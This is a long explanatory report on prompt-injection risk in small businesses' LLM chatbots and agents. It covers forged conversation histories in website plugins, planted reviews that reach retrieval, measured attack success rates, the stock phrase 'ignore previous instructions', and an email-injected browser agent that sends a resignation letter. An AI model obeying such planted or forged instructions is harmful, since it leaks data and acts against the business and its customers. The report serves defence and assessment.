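# Security assessment of LLM applications in small and medium-sized businesses

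## What do small businesses deploy, and what does assessing it involve?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it, one word fragment (a "token") at a time. An LLM application is software that sends text to such a model and shows the reply to someone or acts on it. In a small business, it could be a web shop's chat window or an automated workflow that sorts enquiries and puts appointments into a calendar. The supplier is the firm that provides the application, and the model provider is the company that makes the model, such as OpenAI. The two are often different firms.

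Much of the text that these applications process comes from outsiders, including customers, job applicants, reviewers and anyone else who knows the email address. Some of that text can change what the model says or does. A security assessment is a structured check of what an attacker could make an application reveal or do. Large companies employ people to do this, but a bakery with twelve staff has at most someone who looks after its website. How much a firm of that size can find out and fix with little money and no specialist depends a good deal on what it has installed.

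In this report, "small business" means a small or medium-sized business. The EU defines these as businesses with fewer than 250 staff and a turnover or balance sheet within a set limit. Statistical offices mostly use headcount alone, classing firms with 10 to 49 employees as "small" and those with 50 to 249 as "medium". The main European survey excludes firms with fewer than ten employees, although most firms are that small.

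### How many small businesses use AI

One EU business in five used some form of AI in 2025, according to *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Two years earlier the share was 8.1%, according to Insider.gr's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, a Greek news report on the same statistics. That report and a Croatian one, Bug.hr's *Skoro 20 % tvrtki u EU koristi AI*, also show that large firms use AI far more than small ones. Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) found a similar gap. The newest European figures come from Germany, where Destatis's *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) put the share of firms using AI at 37%, up from 26% a year before. The share among small German firms rose by ten percentage points in that year, so the EU figures for 2025 are probably too low by now.

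The U.S. Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of American firms every two weeks, including the very smallest. Between December 2025 and May 2026, overall AI use was between 17% and 20%, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Use grew among firms with at least 20 employees and did not change significantly among smaller ones. In retail, where shop chatbots would be expected, it was about 14%. The figures had changed little by 9 August 2026, the last survey reading charted in Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size*, when roughly a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used AI.

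| Survey | Small (10–49 staff) | Medium (50–249) | Large (250 or more) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2025 | 17% | 19% for small and medium together | 55% | Insider.gr; Bug.hr |
| Ireland, 2025 | 17.2% | 28.6% | 57.7% | CSO |
| Germany, 2026 | 33% | 49% | 73% | Destatis |
| United States, to May 2026 | under 20% (firms with 1–4 staff) | 32% (firms with 100–249 staff) | 37% | U.S. Census Bureau |

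Every percentage in the table counts any use of AI, so a florist who drafts a newsletter with ChatGPT counts the same as a web shop whose chatbot looks up orders for strangers. Until November 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about AI "in any business function", which includes drafting a newsletter. The European surveys cover a list of technologies, from text analysis and speech recognition to machines that move by themselves, and many of these have nothing to do with language models.

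None of these surveys counts deployed LLM applications. The nearest official figure comes from Eurostat's breakdown of AI use by technology. In 2025, about 7% of small EU firms and 32% of large ones used AI to generate text, speech or code, according to Insider.gr. The 7% still counts the florist and the shop together, and it may leave out owners who do not know that the software they bought includes an assistant.

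A Eurobarometer survey of October 2026 gives a much higher number. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* reports that 42% of small, medium and somewhat larger ("mid-cap") firms use AI or "algorithmic management", and that 47% of those users named customer service as a purpose. Together, these figures imply that about a fifth of the firms surveyed use such tools for customer service. This estimate deserves less weight than it seems to, because algorithmic management includes any digital system that helps managers with tasks and schedules, and most users called their own use limited and experimental.

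AI use is also narrow in the United States. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper on the Census Bureau's AI supplement, reports that 57% of firms using AI do so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales. Firm size may matter less for the adoption of language models than for AI in general. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports the two separately, and adoption rates are closer together among the smaller size groups, especially for LLMs. Based on official figures, perhaps a few in a hundred small European firms had an application that outsiders could write to in 2025, and more have one now, though this estimate is partly a guess.

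### One question in a shop's chat window

Take a web shop that sells shoes. A customer opens the chat window and types that order 4417 hasn't come, and asks whether the boots can go back if they don't fit. A typical application then goes through these steps:

1. The chat window sends the question to the supplier's server, which puts the shop's standing instructions in front of it. These instructions are the system prompt. They might tell the model to be friendly, to talk only about shoes and orders, and never to promise a discount.
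2. The server gives each piece of text a message role: "system" for the standing instructions, "user" for the customer's words, "assistant" for the model's own earlier replies, "tool" for results from other software. The role tells the model how much authority the text has. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the whole conversation so far has to go in again with every new question.
3. The application searches the shop's pages for passages that resemble the question and adds them to the input. This is retrieval. Here it turns up the returns policy and two customer reviews that mention the fit.
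4. The input also describes a tool, meaning a function that the model can call, in this case one that looks up orders. The model produces a line of structured text with the name of the function and the number 4417. Ordinary program code then queries the shop's database and adds the result to the input.
5. From all this the model produces a reply (the parcel left on Tuesday, returns are free for 30 days), and the chat window displays it.

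The model reaches the database only through ordinary code, which either acts on the model's text output or rejects it. A programmer can add a check to this code, such as requiring the customer to also enter the email address on the order. Clever wording can't bypass this check because ordinary code compares the addresses. Without such a check, the code carries out any request the model outputs.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

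In direct prompt injection, the user submits instructions that override the developer's. The shoe shop's customer might type that he is the manager running a test, that the earlier rules no longer apply, and that the assistant should give the delivery address for order 4418.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in content that the application reads, without needing to open the chat window. For example, the attacker posts a favorable review of a pair of boots and adds a sentence telling AI assistants to send anyone who asks about returns to a certain web address for the refund. When a customer later asks about returns, the application retrieves the review because it matches the question, and the model gives the customer the address.

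In a direct attack, the attacker works in his own session and gets what that session can reach. An indirect attack runs in another user's session, with that user's data and permissions, even though the victim has typed nothing unusual.

The same thing can happen to an office assistant. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) demonstrates this with the company's browser agent, a program that clicks and types in a web browser on the user's behalf. An attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. When the user asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email while it works and sends the chief executive a resignation letter in the user's name instead of writing the reply.

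Software cannot simply mark the review or the email as data and forbid the model to obey it. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack that looks very similar. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's input separately, so the database engine can never interpret that input as a command.

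A language model does not separate instructions from data. The system prompt, the customer's question and the five-star review all become one sequence of tokens, and the model applies the same computation to the whole sequence to predict the next token. Message roles do not change this, because they are also only markers in the sequence. Training can make a model much more likely to follow text under the system role than text in a review, but this is only a tendency, and an attacker can keep trying phrasings until one works. Developers sometimes weaken this tendency further by placing retrieved text under a role with more authority than the text should have.

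David C grouped current defences into attempts to detect injections, training models to favour instructions over data, and marking for the model which part of its input is data. All three impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it. He was especially wary of filters that block known bad phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack.

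### A flaw that may never go away

In December 2025, David C concluded from this that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be. OpenAI wrote the same month that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams and social engineering on the web.

The NCSC reached this conclusion from how the models work, while OpenAI reached it by trying to break its own product. OpenAI used reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success) to train a language model to attack its browser agent, and the model found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports. A vendor that calls a fault in its own product unsolvable deserves a little suspicion, since that is also a convenient excuse, but the NCSC sells no browser agent and says much the same. Neither statement is a proof. David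 C wrote about current models, and his argument would not apply to a future design with a real boundary between instructions and data.

They disagree about what to do. OpenAI relies on finding new attacks before outsiders do, then quickly retraining the model against them and shipping the update. It is optimistic that this will keep reducing the risk. A small business can benefit from that work but does not take part in it.

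David C prefers to assume that some attacks on the model will succeed, and to limit the damage they can do. He argued that when a model can call tools, an injection can do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to those tools. Ordinary code outside the model should therefore restrict what the system can do. He also passed on a rule of thumb from an online discussion between two developers, that when a model processes text, its privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the text. In the shoe shop, an assistant that has just read a stranger's review should be able to do only what a stranger could do on the website. If the remaining risk is too high, an LLM may be unsuitable for the task.

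According to David C, people first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks did not peak until around 2010, when a great many websites used databases and few of them had protected themselves. He fears a similar wave of breaches if businesses build generative AI into most applications without considering prompt injection.

### Four routes to deployment

The advice to limit the damage is for whoever controls the tools and the code around the model, which may or may not be the small business itself. The table shows who usually has that control in four common deployment routes, though individual products differ.

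| Route | What the business can inspect | What it can change | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant bundled with bought software, such as an office suite | Settings, and the files and mailboxes within the assistant's reach; seldom the system prompt | Whether the assistant is on, staff permissions, connected sources | Replies and actions, using planted emails and documents in its own accounts |
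| Chatbot plugin or hosted chatbot | Its own part of the system prompt, the pages open to retrieval, usually the transcripts | Those instructions and pages, which tools are on, and the choice of supplier | The chat window from outside, and planted reviews on a copy of the site; the supplier's servers only with permission |
| No-code agent linked to mail or calendar | Prompts, workflow steps, account permissions, run history | All of these, often the model too, and whether a person must approve an action | The whole workflow, using a test mailbox and calendar |
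| Application written in-house | Everything except the inside of the model | System prompt, code, message roles, retrieval, tools, filters, choice of model | Each layer separately, and the whole |

Small businesses have no access to the model's internals in nearly every type of deployment. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can inspect them, but it is very unlikely to retrain the model.

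With a chatbot plugin (a ready-made component that adds an LLM chatbot to a website), the problem layer is the second step of the shoe shop example, where the supplier's code assigns the message roles and relays the conversation. If that code lets a visitor insert text under the system role, even careful instructions from the shop offer little protection, and the shop cannot fix the code. Researchers have measured flaws of this kind in real plugins.

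The no-code agent is in some ways the opposite case. The owner can see and change most of what matters, but has often built something riskier than a chatbot without noticing. An agent that reads incoming mail and can also send mail or edit the calendar could take instructions from anyone who has the address. David C used almost exactly this example when he advised that a model that processes email from random outsiders should not have access to privileged tools. The owner can follow that advice in an afternoon by removing the permission to send or by making the agent save drafts for a person to check.

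The remaining checks for a bundled assistant mostly concern what it can access and how people use it. OpenAI advises users of its browser agent to keep it logged out of accounts the task does not need, read confirmation requests carefully, and give narrow instructions rather than telling it to go through the inbox and do whatever is necessary. OpenAI acknowledges that these precautions make attacks harder but do not remove the risk.

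Building software in-house gives a business the most control but takes the most work. It is also the only option that lets the business decide for itself what to log. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly the model's full input and output and every tool call, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the failed calls may appear in the logs before an attack succeeds.

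### What an assessment measures

Security assessments of LLM applications commonly report an attack success rate:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{attempts that count as successful}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

If a tester makes 200 attempts and 6 succeed, the success rate is 3%. The rate is easy to calculate, but the two counts are hard to get right. Someone has to choose the attempts, and a list of old, well-known attacks will produce a lower rate than one written for the shop being tested. A person or program also has to decide what counts as a success. In a scanner, a program that sends many attack prompts and scores the replies, a component called the evaluator makes that decision. It can count a failed attack as a success or miss a successful one.

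A low rate is also less comforting than it looks, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds would be

$$1 - 0.97^{50} \approx 0.78.$$

The 78% is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent. A prompt that failed once may fail every time, and a good attacker learns from failures. Still, the example shows why a rate per attempt can be very different from a rate per attacker.

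The rate also depends on what the tester attacks. Testers who attack the model alone send prompts straight to it, usually through the provider's API, and score the text it returns. That test leaves out the shop's system prompt, retrieval and order database. To test the whole application, they attack it where an outsider would, through the chat window or a planted review, and check what the system did.

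A model test and an application test can disagree in either direction. Suppose the model gives in to the fake manager and requests order 4418. A model test counts that as a successful attack, but if the shop's code requires the matching email address, the lookup fails. Conversely, a model can resist every prompt on the tester's list while the shop remains vulnerable because its plugin accepts forged system messages from the visitor's browser. Two shops can also run the same model from the same provider, one with a read-only lookup and the other with a tool that issues refunds, and a single model score won't reflect that difference. It therefore makes sense for an application test to define a successful attack by its consequence, such as the chatbot showing a stranger's address or issuing a refund, rather than by whether the reply sounds disobedient.

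An assessment also depends on how much the tester can see. OpenAI's automated attacker proposes an injection, runs it against a simulated copy of the agent, receives a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the attack before finalizing it. This process lets it steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. Most earlier automated testing only got a model to print a certain phrase or call a single tool. A shop owner who tests a hosted chatbot sees only the reply and perhaps a transcript. If the model called a tool and the reply doesn't mention it, the owner will find out only if the supplier keeps a log and lets customers read it.

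## How exposed are the chatbots on small businesses' websites?

Researchers who test commercial chatbots can usually see only the replies, as a shop owner does. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) tested some of the earliest LLM products this way in *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*. They first tried the direct injections known at the time on ten commercial services and got partial results on two. Some services treated whatever the user typed as material to analyse, some forced input and output into a fixed format, and some timed out before the attack produced anything. They then wrote a program that works out from the replies what an application is for and composes an attack to fit. It succeeded against 31 of 36 applications, and ten of the vendors confirmed the finding.

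Success in that test meant only that the application revealed its system prompt or did unrelated work at the vendor's expense. The sample also included Notion, a workplace app with millions of users, so it is a poor guide to chatbots on small businesses' websites. The best evidence on those comes from *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025), a University of California, Santa Barbara study of 17 chatbot plugins and the thousands of websites that use them.

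### Which websites the study covers

Seven of the 17 plugins work only with WordPress, which has over 60% of the market for website-building software. Kaya and colleagues searched the WordPress plugin marketplace, got 116 results, and dropped plugins that had fewer than 50 installations, could not use the site's own content, or only wrote articles. The other ten are commercial products that work on any site, which the researchers found through search engines and comparison articles. They number the plugins by popularity, from P1 (the most popular) to P17, instead of naming them.

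Each plugin leaves a recognisable string in the web page's code. The researchers searched for these strings in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that covered 38 million domains in August 2024. They found 10,417 websites using the plugins in that month's archive and 17,474 in the April 2025 archive, an increase of about two-thirds.

A site's code can contain a chatbot string even if the chatbot doesn't work. In September 2024 the researchers visited a random sample of 200 of the sites, and a chatbot answered on 125 of them. Another 37 showed a chat window that returned errors. Thirty of these used WordPress plugins, which need the owner's own account with the model provider. In 13 cases that account had used up its quota, and two more chatbots still pointed to a model that the provider had withdrawn. Owners who haven't noticed that their chatbot has stopped working are unlikely to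 notice an attack on it.

The study did not record how many staff each organisation had. Business sites and web shops are among the most common categories, and only 7.5% of the sites rank among the million most popular on the web, which is consistent with most of the organisations being small. The sites also include those of local governments, universities and a few airports.

The researchers left out larger hosted products such as Zendesk, Tidio and Intercom, reasoning that they cost more and are generally less prone to these flaws. They did not test that assumption, though it may well be right. They also left out website builders such as Wix, whose chat features run on the builder's own servers and leave no clear trace in the page. Many small businesses use these products, and their exposure is unknown.

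### Conversation histories that a visitor can forge

A chatbot plugin can store the conversation history on a server, through a storage feature of the model provider, or in the visitor's browser, which sends it back with every new question. Eight of the 17 plugins stored it in the browser, and about 8,000 websites used those eight in August 2024.

Visitors can change what their browsers send. None of the eight plugins checked that the conversation history a browser returned matched the one they had sent. A visitor could therefore add messages that the chatbot had never produced and give them the "assistant" role. In seven of the eight plugins, the visitor could also use the "system" role, which is meant for the site owner.

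Kaya and colleagues tried to extract the chatbot's system prompt on 300 live websites that used P1, the most popular plugin. Asking directly worked on 1% of sites. Adding a forged system message to the conversation history worked on 56%, and adding a forged assistant message worked on 55%. At least one of the two forgeries worked on 219 sites (73%). The researchers used only their own temporary chat sessions, included contact details in every request and offered site owners a way to opt out.

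Most of the system prompts obtained were not worth stealing. About three-quarters were light variations on standard templates, and 31% were exact copies. The result matters more as a measure of how much control owners have over their chatbots. About 97% of these prompts told the chatbot to turn down questions outside its job, so nearly all the owners had set some restriction, often only because the template included one.

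The plugins' dashboards showed neither the forged messages nor a warning about them, so owners who read the transcripts would have seen nothing odd. With three of the WordPress plugins, owners could find the forged text in the logs of their own accounts with the model provider, if they knew to look there.

The researchers also found that four plugins exposed the owner's system prompt to visitors in readable form. One sent the owner's OpenAI access key to the visitor's browser, where anyone could copy it and use up the owner's credit. Some live chatbots gave out email addresses and details of past customer-service exchanges, because site owners had loaded these into the chatbot and no plugin had a tool to filter them out.

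### Reviews in the chatbot's input

Fifteen of the plugins can automatically read the owner's web pages so that the chatbot can answer questions about the shop's products. They strip out the layout and keep all the visible text, so the owner's product descriptions and strangers' reviews go into the same store of passages without labels to distinguish them.

Most of the plugins also gave retrieved text too much authority when they passed it to the model. Model providers train their models to give text under the "tool" role the least authority, so retrieved text belongs there, but only one of the 15 plugins used that role. Seven used the system role, four the assistant role and three the user role. For most of the commercial plugins, the researchers had to infer the role by questioning the chatbot, so one or two of these may be wrong, but that would not change the overall pattern.

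Unlike a forged history, a planted review stays in the store of passages until someone deletes it, so the chatbot can retrieve it for every customer who asks about that product. Only two of the plugins showed the owner which passages the chatbot had used.

Kaya and colleagues checked how often this happens in a random sample of 100 web shops with a working P1 chatbot. Forty-one let customers post reviews or comments, and 36 displayed them on product pages. The researchers asked the chatbot at each of these 36 shops about a particular customer's complaint. Thirteen answered with details from the review, so text written by outsiders had reached the model.

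The 13% is the share of sampled shops with a route open to attack. The researchers planted nothing and had no evidence that anyone else had. With a sample of 100, the true share could be between about 8% and 21%, and all the shops used the same plugin. The researchers think the figure is too low, and that seems likely. They asked each chatbot at most five questions, several chatbots declined to discuss individual customers, and a stranger's text can get onto a page through contact forms, guest posts and social media feeds as well as reviews.

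### What decides whether an attack works

Kaya and colleagues could not attack real shops to find out what makes an injection succeed, so they rebuilt a plugin's main functions on their own machines and loaded it with 35 product pages from a water bottle shop. They tested 11 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, running each combination of settings ten times.

The system prompts are based on ones collected from live sites. The lax prompt, from a template behind 36% of those collected, tells the model to act as a helpful sales agent and sets no firm limits on unrelated tasks. The strict prompt, from a template behind 33%, forbids tasks outside that role. A third version adds an explicit ban on programming.

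The attacker had three goals. The first was to get the system prompt. The second was to make the chatbot write a computer program, as an example of using the model at the shop's expense. The third was to get his own web link into a Slack (workplace messaging) channel that the whole staff reads, through a tool that posts a notice there when a customer mentions certain topics. The table gives average success rates.

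| Attacker's goal | Shop's system prompt | Ordinary visitor's message | Forged assistant message | Forged system message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | Lax | 28% | 41% | 54% |
| | Strict | 0% | 38% | 60% |
| | Strict, with coding ban | 1% | 42% | 60% |
| Write a program | Lax | 10% | 59% | 98% |
| | Strict | 0% | 38% | 62% |
| | Strict, with coding ban | 0% | 15% | 24% |
| Misuse the Slack tool | Lax | 37% | 48% | 30% |
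| | Strict | 38% | 67% | 40% |
| | Strict, with coding ban | 37% | 71% | 60% |

The last column covers only the five OpenAI models, because the other six do not accept extra system messages mid-conversation. The other two columns cover all eleven models.

In the rows on writing a program, an ordinary visitor succeeded against the lax prompt 10% of the time, and a visitor who forged a system message succeeded 98% of the time. Stricter wording reduced the ordinary visitor's success rate to zero. The explicit ban, a sentence that an owner can add in a minute, reduced the success rate with a forged system message to 24%.

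In the rows on the Slack tool, by contrast, stricter wording made no difference to the ordinary visitor's success, and the forged messages succeeded more often. Stricter wording probably didn't help because a strict system prompt defines the chatbot's job, and sending notices to Slack is part of that job. The attack changed only where the notice went and what it contained, so a rule against unrelated tasks did not apply to it. Kaya and colleagues concluded that the wording of the system prompt and the wording of a tool's own instructions are largely separate lines of defence. It is unclear why the forged messages did better under stricter prompts, and with ten runs per setting, some of the rise may be chance.

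The rate for an ordinary visitor, 37% overall, varied widely between models. Google's three models misused the tool in every run, under all three prompts. OpenAI's five models misused it in 2 of 150 runs. Of Anthropic's three models, the smallest misused it in every run and the two larger ones did so in 2 of 60 runs.

To test planted reviews, the researchers posed as a rival bottle brand and put a review on a product page. A customer then asked the chatbot an innocent question about that product. The attack succeeded if the chatbot searched the web for the rival's name and gave the customer the links. It worked in 28% to 41% of runs, depending on the other settings, when retrieved passages were appended to the system prompt, as P2 and probably P1 do. It worked in 6% to 13% when the passages came under the tool role. A strict system prompt helped moderately, as did tags marking the passage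 as data.

These rates are probably not the highest an attacker could reach. The researchers deliberately used simple attacks. They drafted five wordings for each goal and kept the one that worked best in a short trial. In a smaller experiment, the best-known trick, telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions, did worst, probably because model providers train against it. Blunt commands without that preamble, placed in a planted review, sometimes worked about four times as well as the main attacks. Ten runs are also too few to show that a setting is safe. An attack that works a quarter of the time would fail in all ten runs about once in 18 tries.

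In early 2025 most of these chatbots could do little except talk. P1 added tools in February 2025, and by April 144 of its chatbots had some switched on, about 2% of the sites that used it. Most had a web search or a link to a booking calendar, and 42 had tools written by the site's own developers. P1 leaked information about these custom tools which suggested that they could look up orders, recover passwords and access databases. The researchers couldn't test them without risking damage, and the potential harm to a business depends on the tool. Two percent within about three months of launch is fast adoption, and the share is very likely higher now.

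### Two cheap defences

The basic repairs are ordinary programming work for the supplier. It can keep the conversation history on its own server, or cryptographically sign each message so that the server can detect forgeries. It can also put retrieved text under the tool role.

Kaya and colleagues did not expect plugin developers to pay for the more elaborate defences in the research literature, so they built two inexpensive ones. The first, UGCBuster (for "user-generated content"), finds the parts of a web page that outsiders wrote. Because reviews on a shop's pages usually sit in the same kind of container in the page's code, the program groups text by its position in that code. It then uses a language model to look for signs of outside authorship, such as usernames, dates and star ratings, and lists the containers that the plugin should leave out.

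The method found the right containers on three pages from each of ten real shops, with one false alarm. It cost about five cents a page, so a shop with 200 product pages would pay around $10 to check them all. The harm to customers may be larger than this expense, because a chatbot without the reviews gives worse advice if the reviews are where people mention that a boot runs small. The researchers suggest that an owner who wants to keep the reviews at least have the plugin mark them as data, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

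The other defence uses a language model to rewrite a tool's instructions and add rules, for instance that the Slack tool may post only to the channel and on the topics that the owner has set. When the researchers repeated their attacks, success rates fell by 40% to 75%. That is a good result for a few lines of text, but at least a quarter of the previously successful attacks still worked. Hard-coding the channel would stop this particular attack completely, because the model would no longer choose where the notice goes.

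The researchers tested the rewritten tool instructions with the same attacks as before, without adapting the attacks to get around the new rules. The paper's peer reviewers at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy noted that it remains unclear how well either defence would withstand adapted attacks. For example, an attacker who disguises a product review as part of the product description might get past UGCBuster.

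### What the suppliers did

In October 2024 the researchers sent a technical description of the history flaw to the eight suppliers. Four replied within three days. By December, P1's supplier had moved the conversation history to its own servers and written stricter templates for its customers, which included a ban on programming. Because P1 runs as an online service, the fix presumably reached all its customers at once.

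The supplier of P2, a WordPress plugin, acknowledged the problem but said that some customers' workflows rely on being able to change messages. P2 now logs a warning when it detects a forged message but still accepts it. The other six suppliers had taken no action on this flaw when the paper appeared, though one promptly fixed the exposure of its customers' system prompts. Another only partly fixed the leak of access keys, even after a second notice.

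The fix at P1 covered about half of the affected sites. But the number of sites using the seven plugins without a fix grew from 3,800 in summer 2024 to roughly 5,700 by April 2025, which offset about half of that reduction. Not all of these sites have a working chatbot.

The researchers also told the suppliers of P1 and P2 about planted reviews, and neither had done anything about them. This flaw is harder to fix because reading the whole website makes these plugins easy to set up.

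The WordPress plugins P2 and P7 had each received more than ten public vulnerability reports for traditional web flaws such as SQL injection. But in nearly two years nobody had reported that they accepted forged conversations, though checking what a browser sends is one of the oldest rules of web programming. A shop owner could not have found this flaw from the chat window without knowing how to alter the browser's requests, which is one argument for testing at the supplier.

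### Would a newer model solve the problem?

One objection is that the models in these experiments date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Model providers have since worked hard to defend against prompt injection, and newer models resist it better.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan with support from several model providers and the UK's AI Security Institute. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, hiding instructions in emails, product reviews, code and web pages. To win, they usually had to make the model do something harmful without any sign of it in its reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model failed at least once, and Opus 4.5 did so in 13 of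 37 scenarios. Real attackers would probably succeed less often, because the participants could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for.

Anthropic used a newer set of 1,130 attacks from Gray Swan in its July 2026 system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Opus 5. The chance that an attacker succeeded within 15 tries was 2.0% for Opus 5, 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison calls for some caution because Anthropic was testing its rivals, but Gray Swan also publishes independent results. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon now do best, at 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind.

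Google's older models were the weakest in both the competition and the plugin experiments, but a shop that chose its model by those rankings would have been relying on outdated information within about a year. Recent models can also be vulnerable. In the same tracker, attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3% of the time, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues found no significant link between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. The developer and its training methods seemed to matter more.

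Direct injection looks closest to being solved. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), a second-hand news report, states that OpenAI put the model's resistance at 99.99% for direct attacks and 97.13% for indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same gap for the previous model. If these figures are roughly right, a shop chatbot that runs on a current top model, labels its messages correctly and reads no text written by outsiders is fairly safe from visitors who try to manipulate it through the chat window, a level of protection the shops in the 2025 study could not count on.

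There are reasons to discount such scores a little. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models had saturated the common tests, which had become too easy to tell good models apart, so it trained a stronger automated attacker. PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach* to have broken the leading models of every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, though it sells protection against these attacks and so has an interest in finding them.

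Results also depend heavily on the test. In the competition, 0.5% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, the success rate was 4.7% for a single attempt and 63% for a hundred. In Anthropic's own browser tests, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7% of the time without extra safeguards and never with them. Those safeguards include separate programs in Anthropic's own products that inspect incoming content and block dangerous tool calls. A plugin supplier that connects to the bare model would probably have to build its own safeguards.

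A small business may not be running one of these models. Several plugins let the owner choose the model, and two chatbots that no longer worked were still set to use a withdrawn one, which suggests that some owners never revisit their choice. Kaya and colleagues tried to identify the models behind the live chatbots but gave up because the chatbots' own answers were unreliable. Less capable versions can also be much easier to attack. In Anthropic's comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna failed within 15 tries 43.9% of the time, more than twice as often as Sol.

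Anthropic defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in tool results, so its tests put the attacker's text in content the model is meant to treat as untrusted. The competition's tests mostly did the same. None of these 2026 scores covers plugins that put a customer's review into the system prompt or accept a forged system message, where an attacker's text can reach the model as trusted instructions.

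Kaya and colleagues explain why a good score may not carry over. Providers train a model on examples in which it refuses a user's attempt to override the system prompt, so it learns to discount commands with a low-authority label. If the plugin attaches the wrong label, the model receives the same words as a legitimate order from the site owner, which its training rewards it for following.

Their results support this for the models of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 never misused the Slack tool in 30 runs when the attack came from an ordinary visitor, but misused it in all 30 when the attack came as a forged assistant message. With planted reviews, it failed in 2 of 60 runs when the review came under the tool role and in 49 of 60 when the plugin appended the review to the system prompt. OpenAI's o4-mini failed in 1 of 60 and 52 of 60 runs, respectively. Two weaker models, GPT-4o mini and Claude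 Haiku 3.5, never failed when the review was in the system prompt. The researchers suspect that the more capable models are better at following whatever is in the system prompt.

If they are right, an upgrade could make such a plugin more dangerous. This inference is based on only a few models, though, and 2026 models may have learned to treat a review as untrusted text wherever it appears. Anthropic's and Google's models in the study did not accept a second system message, so a forged one usually produced an error. This check does not stop forged assistant messages, or a review that the plugin itself has pasted into the single allowed system prompt.

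## What harm has prompt injection done, and what could it cost a small business?

Strangers' reviews can reach a shop's chatbot, but Kaya and colleagues had no evidence that anyone had used them for an attack. Evidence of past attacks on small businesses is much harder to find than evidence of what attackers could do.

The harm an injection can do is limited by what the application can access and do. A chatbot that can only reply with text can still run up a bill, reveal its instructions or make absurd promises, and most public cases are of this kind. A chatbot that looks up orders can also give away customers' details, and one that sends email can write to strangers in the business's name.

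### Free answers and copied instructions

In December 2023, Chris White was looking at cars on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California dealership, when he noticed that its chat window was "powered by ChatGPT". He told Business Insider that he asked it for a Python script and it wrote one. The article is in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. White's screenshots spread, and other visitors soon got the chatbot to explain the Communist Manifesto, according to Futurism.

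Someone pays the model provider for every such reply. A script or two costs very little, and an owner can cap the loss by setting a monthly spending limit. But once freeloaders use up that limit, the chatbot stops answering customers too.

Some stories of this kind are false. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* traces a viral claim that McDonald's customer-service chatbot would debug code for free. A source familiar with the matter told the magazine that an internal investigation had found no evidence of this and that the screenshots were probably fraudulent. A Chipotle spokesperson said that a nearly identical post was Photoshopped and that the company's chatbot does not use generative AI. A claim about Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, looks more genuine. Reddit users claimed to have got past its keyword filter and used the Claude model behind it without paying.

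In *Testing Prompt Injection Attacks with promptmap2*, a developer who writes as utkusen gives the clearest account of system prompt theft. He had launched a writing service called NotLikeAI and announced it on Twitter. An hour later, a stranger sent him its exact system prompts, which he considered more or less a trade secret. He tried the stranger's attack and it failed. The stranger explained that it had worked once in eleven attempts, so the developer could easily have missed it in a few tries.

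He tells this story to introduce his own scanner, and he is its only source. The harm is plausible in his case because the prompts were most of the product, and a competitor could have used them to clone the service. A shop loses much less, because its system prompt is usually close to a standard template.

### Offers the shop did not mean to make

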